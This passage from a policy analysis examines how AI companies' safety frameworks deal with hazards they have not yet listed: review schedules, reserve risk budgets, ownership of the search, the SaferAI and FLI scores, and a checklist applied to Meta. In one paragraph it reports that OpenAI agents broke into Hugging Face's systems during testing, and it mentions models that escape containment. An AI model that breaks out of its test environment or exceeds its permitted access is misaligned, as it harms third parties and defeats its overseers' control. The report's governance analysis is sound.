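| 3 months | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Meta reviews its framework at least every twelve months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, models that could complete half-hour tasks just after one review could complete two-hour tasks eight months later. Meta starts closer testing for loss of control at two hours, but it would test those models against a list of scenarios that it last reviewed when models could complete only half-hour tasks.

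A company can choose an interval by deciding how much growth in abilities it will tolerate between reviews. If it will tolerate no more than a doubling, it needs a review at least every four months. It should also count the time a decision takes. A hazard that appears the day after a quarterly review may wait three months for the next review and two more for a decision, during which abilities grow 2.4-fold. With yearly reviews, the wait could be fourteen months, during which abilities grow more than elevenfold.

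Reviewing the list more often has diminishing returns. If new hazards appear at random times, each one waits on average half the time between reviews before the company considers it. If a hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe until the company acts, the average wait adds a risk of 50 in 100,000 with yearly reviews, 12.5 in 100,000 with quarterly reviews and about 4 in 100,000 with monthly reviews. Moving from quarterly to monthly reviews therefore removes much less risk than moving from yearly to quarterly, and monthly reviews may become a formality. A reasonable schedule is to screen signals continuously, make decisions every quarter and reconsider the whole list once a year.

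### When to review early

Task length measures ability, not danger, and a hazard can appear while abilities stand still. Meta therefore updates its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own compliance, has materially suffered. This standard is sensible, but someone has to form that belief before anything happens. A drafter can add events that start a review automatically:

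- A model gains a tool, a permission or a type of input that no earlier model had.
- An incident or near miss at any company follows a route that none of the company's scenarios include.
- A safeguard fails after the company relied on it to close a case.
- Use of the model in one sector has grown tenfold since the last review.
- An outside body, such as the EU's scientific panel, formally raises a hazard.

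The UK government's 2023 document likewise suggests a new risk assessment when a company fine-tunes a model or gives it new tools, but Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating after a "non-material" change of this kind. The presumption saves work, but a tool that adds almost nothing to a model's skill in hacking or biology, such as software for placing hospital orders, can still create a new way to cause harm.

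In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covered cyber offence and loss of control, and Meta's watch list included models that escape containment, even during evaluation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI then paused some training and research and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, though OpenAI said the changes were not solely a response to the break-in. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release. Companies searching for hazards should therefore consider when each listed hazard could occur, including during their own tests.

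### Paying for a new entry from the reserve

A newly listed hazard needs its own limit, which comes out of the reserve. The illustrative budget totals 10 in 100,000 per year, with 20% held in reserve. The hospital orders carry an estimated risk of 0.8 in 100,000, or 8% of the total, so listing them cuts the reserve to 12%. The last column of the table shows the budget if the regulator then restores the reserve to 20% by cutting the three older limits by a tenth. The table's figures are chances in 100,000 per year.

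| | Before | After listing | After refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ordering | Unlisted | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reserve | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Listing the hazard moves its existing risk out of the unlisted total without reducing it. The risk falls only when the cap on orders takes effect. The company can then lower the new limit and return the difference to the reserve.

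The 8% also leaves no safety margin. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the limit should be 1.6 in 100,000, and only 0.4 in 100,000 would remain in the reserve. If the estimate were 3 in 100,000, the reserve could not cover it, and the company would have to reduce the hazard or accept lower limits for other hazards before it continued.

Campos and colleagues would divide a risk budget partly according to each capability's expected benefits and the company's priorities, so a company that values coding could allow more cyber risk. The reserve for unlisted hazards is at a disadvantage when the budget is negotiated, because nobody can point to a product that depends on it. Its rules should therefore be set beforehand.

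### Whether to refill the reserve

One view is against refilling the reserve. The regulator set aside 20% for unlisted hazards, and now that one of them has been listed, less unlisted risk should remain. Refilling the reserve would also cut every other team's limit by a tenth because one team reported the hospital orders, so the next team to find a hazard might keep quiet.

The argument for refilling is that finding a hazard is evidence about how many others are missing. Suppose analysts think the list is equally likely to lack 2 hazards or 10, so they expect 6. A year's search has a 10% chance of finding each hazard, and it finds exactly one. That result has a probability of about 39% if 10 hazards are missing and 18% if 2 are, so the analysts should raise the probability of 10 from 50% to 68%. They should now expect about 6.5 further hazards, more than the 6 they expected before the search.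 If the search had found nothing, they should have lowered their estimate to 4.4.

The result depends on how unsure the analysts were. If they had been certain that the list lacked exactly 6 hazards, finding one would have left 5, and they would have had no reason to refill the allowance for unlisted hazards. Software testers usually find frequent faults first. If hazard searches also find frequent hazards first, the remaining risk may fall even while the expected number of unlisted hazards rises.

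A planned search is working as intended when it finds a new hazard. If the company instead learns of the hazard from an accident or an outsider, its own search missed it, and the company has more reason to think that the search is missing others.

A rule between automatic refilling and a permanent cut seems best. A drafter could require the regulator to refill the reserve if an accident or an outsider revealed the new hazard, or if it was the second hazard added to the list within twelve months. In other cases, the reserve could stay at its lower level until the yearly review, but never fall below a fixed minimum such as 10%. The refill has to come from the limits for listed hazards, because raising the total budget would mean accepting more risk.

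### Removing a hazard

If a company only adds to its list, it will eventually spread its attention too thinly. Meta may remove an outcome or threat scenario that no longer meets its criteria, and it publishes a justification whenever it changes its framework. A company has good reason to remove an entry if a change in the world has closed off that route to harm, or if another entry now covers the same hazard. The fact that a model has reached the threshold, that the tests are expensive, or that competitors already sell the same ability does not justify removal.

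Removing a hazard from the list should require evidence at least as strong as the evidence for listing it, and people with no role in the release should approve the removal. The hazard should then stay on the watch list for at least a year while the company continues a cheaper version of the tests. General safeguards that the threshold triggered, such as tighter control of the model weights, should stay unless the company can separately justify dropping them.

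Any share of the budget freed from a listed hazard goes back to the reserve. Without this rule, a company could list a hazard at 8%, later lower the estimate to 2%, and give the other 6% to cyberattack. That would turn part of the reserve into extra budget for a domain already on the list, which the budget rules are meant to prevent.

If a company drops a hazard from its list and another process takes over, the framework should name that process. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it named other measures, including its specification of how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. A drafter should also ask who runs the new process, what level of harm would make that person act, and when the company will check that it works.

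### How searches fail

Campos and colleagues want a named senior manager to own each risk. Nobody owns an unlisted hazard, so one person should be responsible for any hazard not yet assigned to someone else. That person also needs staff who will stay in place through a reorganisation. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If a framework names the post that runs the search for new hazards, outsiders can at least ask who holds it.

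A search can also stall when someone is responsible for it but has no deadline. The team may find each new signal slightly too uncertain to act on, and wait for better evidence while the model gains users. One remedy is to set a deadline for each case and count overdue cases against the reserve at the default amount for unmeasured hazards, which gives senior managers a reason to want a prompt decision.

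Some signals of new hazards never reach anyone who can decide what to do about them. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at every level have reasons to report good news, and that senior management may receive only a small fraction of the information it needs. If each of four levels passes on 70% of the warnings it receives, only about 24% reach the top. Staff therefore need a way to report directly, and anonymously if they wish. Meta's planned reporting procedures also include regular updates to the employee on the status of their report.

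A company can expose all of these failures by publishing each quarter how many signals it received, how many it closed, how many led to a new entry, and how old the oldest undecided case is. If a company receives hundreds of signals but never adds a hazard, its list may already be very good, but the company should have to explain why it thinks so.

### Searching alone or together

A company can observe its own models more closely than anyone else can. It can test them before release, read usage logs and act on what it finds the same day. But it learns little about other companies' incidents, and it loses money when it finds a reason to delay a release.

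Shared searches can reveal patterns that no single company would notice. If ten companies each log one strange failure of the same type, only someone who combines the logs can see that it has happened ten times. The Forum describes channels through which developers can disclose such findings to each other, but these are voluntary. Government arrangements are also patchy. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

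Public institutes that test models from several companies can compare them and have no product to sell, but they depend on the access that companies give them. Embedding outside assessors in a company is a compromise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes assessments of alignment, safeguards and monitoring by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors may well come across unlisted hazards, but a company that wants them to search for these should include that in their assignment.

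The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues cite its 2026 edition as an example of work that maps the existing consensus on AI safety risks and practices. A company can check its list of hazards against such a review and explain why it left any out. The review is less suited to early warning, because consensus takes time to form and the first sign of a new hazard may be one engineer's odd observation.

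Sharing a detailed description of a new hazard may also help someone exploit it. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. Companies could first tell a small group what kind of hazard they have found and which safeguard works against it, then publish the details once others have had time to protect themselves. An institute that receives such a warning usually cannot withdraw a model, so every company should name a contact who must answer the institute within a fixed number of days.

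## Judging whether a framework deals with unlisted hazards

Customers, investors and most regulators cannot watch a company search for new hazards, so they must judge the search from what the company publishes. Two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, have done this for most of the leading developers. Both found very little on unlisted hazards. But their scores are easy to misread, and some are for frameworks that companies have since replaced.

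### The SaferAI study

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention a practice, 10% for a bare reference, 25% for limited information, and so on up to 100%. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

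Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, according to the latest version of the paper, though its abstract still gives 51%.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on identifying previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. To score well, a company had to commit to open-ended red teaming that looks for new kinds of risk, and to describe the method, the testers' expertise, and the time and access they would have. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, hinted that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for "emerging risks". No company said it intended to look for categories of risk it had not yet identified.

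An earlier grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which covers five companies and uses the same structure, shows how such a score is calculated. Internal testing counts for 70% of the criterion and external testing for 30%. Within internal testing, method counts for 70% and expertise for 30%. OpenAI scored 10% for expertise and zero for method, which gave it 3% for internal testing. The other four companies scored zero.

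The sheet also shows how little this criterion affects the total. It counts for a fifth of the identification score, which is itself a quarter of the overall score, so it contributes

$$0.20 \times 0.25 = 5\%.$$

If the study kept these weights, a company with the median total of 18% and a score of 0% here could reach at most 23% by committing to a perfect search. A company with perfect scores on everything else could reach 95% without looking for new hazards. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to how companies handle unlisted hazards, and the individual criteria are more useful.

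Two other criteria concern new risks that appear after release. Meta scored 50% for its expert workshops and 75% for its plans to design new assessments around the workshops' findings. Cohere also scored 50% for its process, although that process mostly covers security flaws. On both criteria, most companies scored 10% or less.

### How the Future of Life Institute treats the same question

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Reviewers receive a sheet of evidence on each company's framework, with a row on unknown risks, but give the whole framework a single letter grade. Each reviewer decides how much each row matters, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Anthropic's B-minus for its framework is the highest in the index, but nobody outside can tell whether its handling of unknown risks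 raised or lowered that grade.

The Future of Life Institute's text in the row is more informative than the grade. The institute found that Anthropic specifies no measures for identifying new risk domains before release, and that xAI has no explicit process for finding unknown risks. These findings agree with SaferAI's low scores for both companies.

The assessments seem to disagree about Meta mostly because they classify the same evidence differently. In a sheet on the 2025 frameworks, the Future of Life Institute lists Meta's workshops under unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues count them as monitoring after release, so Meta scores at most 10% on one criterion and 50% on another. A reader who looked up only the first score would conclude that Meta had almost nothing in place for unlisted hazards.

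The 2025 and 2026 sheets differ on how much credit Google DeepMind deserves for promising to keep assessing other risk domains. The 2025 sheet credits the promise, along with the company's "early warning" tests. Those tests are meant to flag models that are approaching a listed capability level, so they are weak evidence that the company is searching for anything else. The 2026 sheet mentions only the promise. SaferAI gave the promise little or no credit, which seems right because it includes no method or date.

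The Institute credits OpenAI for red teaming and bug bounties that look for unknown vulnerabilities in its "corporate, research, and product systems". This sounds more like computer security, which would include finding flaws in payroll software, than a search for new ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

Agreement between the two organisations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. However, a separate panel gave the grades.

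Developers can describe their practices in the Institute's survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed in 2026. Of its 35 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing and 9 are about safety practices, frameworks and teams, so companies have limited room to explain how they search for new hazards. Companies also complete the survey before the reviewers see the evidence, so they can't use it to respond to their grades.

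### What the scores cannot show

SaferAI graded only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for a search that it carried out but didn't promise to repeat. Anthropic's open-ended red teaming, described in a 2022 research paper, didn't count, and neither did OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which found the voice imitation described in the previous section. This rule makes sense because a company can drop a practice it never promised. But a promise doesn't prove that the company follows through. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests.

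The scores also reflect whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is. A company could score well by committing to quarterly workshops, even if it invited the same five virologists each time and might therefore miss hazards outside their field.

Some of the scoring is debatable. Cohere says it left nuclear risks and self-replicating models out of its framework because the research on them is immature, yet only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. Cohere's low score is defensible, because a lack of good studies doesn't show that a risk is small, but another assessor might have given it 25%. Two researchers reviewed all the scores, and the paper includes the quotation and reasoning behind each one, so readers can check them. It also discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall with 24%.

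More fundamentally, the criteria favour one model of risk management. They come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and three of its authors also worked on the study. The model is a reasonable benchmark, since Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI practices often conflict with established risk management, or may even undermine it. But under the unknown-risks criterion, frameworks earn credit for a particular kind of search and none for a catch-all clause, a reserve, or safeguards that work without naming the hazard.

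Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to show that it had left out no substantial threat, which is the policy's closest equivalent to a catch-all for unlisted hazards. Stelling and colleagues discuss this duty under risk modelling. On unknown risks, Anthropic scored no better than companies with no such duty.

### Scores that no longer fit

Companies rewrote several of these frameworks in 2026. The table compares the texts behind the scores with the latest ones.

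| Developer | Scored by Stelling and colleagues | Graded by the Future of Life Institute in 2026 | Do the grades still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.2, April 2026, plus a separate compliance framework | The SaferAI score does not; the Institute's is two versions old |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | The SaferAI score fits only in part |
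| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Its 2025 framework and the April 2026 replacement | The SaferAI score does not |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | The same text | Yes, until OpenAI finishes its rewrite |
| xAI | August 2025 | The same text | Yes, as of June 2026 |

Anthropic's SaferAI score is the most out of date. The company got 100% for how often it would test its models, because version 2.2 of its policy set both a time interval and an increase in compute for testing. It got 50% for its commitment to pause, but the February 2026 rewrite removed the promise to pause unilaterally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic replaced its fixed safety levels with a requirement to make a strong case for safety, so scores based on those levels no longer apply.

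Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattack and harmful manipulation, but the company's scaling policy has no threshold for either. A company can therefore list a hazard in one document and omit it from another. An assessor should ask for every document the company treats as binding, and ask which one prevails if they conflict.

Google DeepMind's score for unknown risks probably still applies to version 3.1 of its framework, which has nearly the same promise as version 3.0 to assess whether severe risks might arise in other domains. The wording changed only from "severe risks" to "significant or severe risks". Meta changed its framework much more. It added loss of control to its domains and now publishes a watch list, so its 23% score for identifying risks applies to an earlier version with a narrower scope.

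### A checklist for assessors

An assessor who cares about unlisted hazards needs fewer questions than SaferAI asked, and more evidence for each answer.

| What the framework should contain | Evidence to ask for | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stated scope | Each hazard the company considered and left out, the reason, and who deals with it instead | A list of domains with no exclusions |
| A catch-all trigger with a consequence | The clause, a dated decision on whether it applied to the latest model, and any exceptions | "We will respond as appropriate" |
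| A reserve, or a reason for having none | The total risk budget, its shares and any transfers; otherwise, the reason and the measures used instead | "Our thresholds are conservative" |
| A scanning schedule with an owner | Dates of the last four searches, who took part, and the post responsible | "We consult experts where relevant" |
| Dated decisions on candidate hazards | The risk register, including closed cases | A watch list with no deadlines |
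| A change log | The old and new texts, with a reason for each change | A new version and a blog post about improvements |

The exceptions to a catch-all clause matter as much as the clause itself. Several companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards if competitors lack similar ones, and one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought that all the developers with frameworks do. An assessor should ask whether this exception also applies to unlisted hazards, because competitors will rarely have safeguards against a hazard that only one company has noticed.

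For each line, the assessor can record one of three results: the framework doesn't contain it, the framework contains it but the company has shown no records of doing it, or the records show that the company does it. The assessor should not average these results, because a perfect change log doesn't make up for a catch-all with no consequence.

The assessor should also choose some hazards to trace, such as AI-controlled drones, mass persuasion, and the automatic ordering of hospital medicines. For each, the company has to produce the date when someone first raised it, the decision, the reason, and the name of the person who decided. If the company has never considered one of them, the assessor can watch how it handles the case from the beginning. The company doesn't know in advance which hazards the assessor will pick, so it can't prepare records for only those.

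### The checklist applied to Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is a useful test because it contains more on new hazards than most other frameworks. The table uses only what Meta has published.

| Line | What Meta provides | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Three domains, four criteria for inclusion, and a watch list; other company processes handle slow harms | The lists and criteria, but not whether the other processes work |
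| Catch-all | Wording on novel risks in the critical tier, where development stops until Meta has reduced the risk | The wording, but not how Meta reads it or whether anyone has applied it |
| Reserve | None, and no total risk budget | That both are missing |
| Scanning | Workshops with experts, and a review of the framework at least every twelve months | Very little, since a review need not produce a new text |
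| Dated decisions | A watch list without deadlines | That there are no deadlines, but not whether Meta keeps a register |
| Change log | A promise to justify each change publicly | Nearly everything |

Meta is more open about scope than companies that list their domains without explaining them. But unlike Google DeepMind, it has no domain for harmful manipulation. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's 2025 text gave criteria for including risks but didn't explain why the excluded risks failed them. An assessor could ask Meta which of its four criteria harmful manipulation fails, and what evidence supports that.

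The catch-all is the hardest line to judge because Meta's wording probably depends on a threat scenario that someone has already described. Until Meta says otherwise, an outsider should count this line as only partly met.

Meta has no reserve for unlisted hazards, and no other developer appears to have one either. The checklist also accepts a reason for having none. Meta explains that risks are hard to quantify, which is a fair reason not to publish a precise number, but it doesn't explain how it allows for unlisted hazards when it decides that the total risk is acceptable. It therefore doesn't meet this line of the checklist.

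Meta's workshops to identify new outcomes and scenarios have some value, but one of the triggers for them depends on known threats. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta holds these workshops as part of a threat-modelling exercise when it finds that a model is likely to contribute substantially to a threat scenario. A model with an entirely new kind of danger might not contribute to any existing scenario, so it would not trigger the exercise. Meta also runs workshops periodically, without needing such a finding. The 2025 text didn't specify an interval, so an assessor should ask how often these workshops take place and who must make sure they happen.

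Meta could easily meet the requirement for the watch list by adding three dates to each entry: when Meta added it, when Meta last examined it, and the deadline for deciding whether to give it a threshold. Outsiders could then see an overdue decision without learning anything that would help an attacker.

The change log is the line that outsiders can test best, because they can compare the old text with the new and check whether the company justified each change. Stelling and colleagues did this for two other companies. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three governance councils with "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. Neither company clearly justified its changes. METR lists plans for regular updates among the common elements of these frameworks, so assessors will have many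 more versions to compare. They should save a copy of each version before the company replaces it.

An assessor can check Meta's addition of loss of control to its framework, its new baseline for "net new" risks, and what the Future of Life Institute describes as backsliding on commitments to pause. If Meta gave a reason for the first two but not the third, it would be worth asking why.

Judged on its published text alone, Meta meets the change-log line, partly meets the lines for scope, catch-all and scanning, and doesn't meet the other two. Only people with access to its records, such as auditors, regulators or assessors working inside the company, could improve on that judgement, and they would need the right to publish what they find. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings, so an assessor should get that promise in writing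 before starting work.
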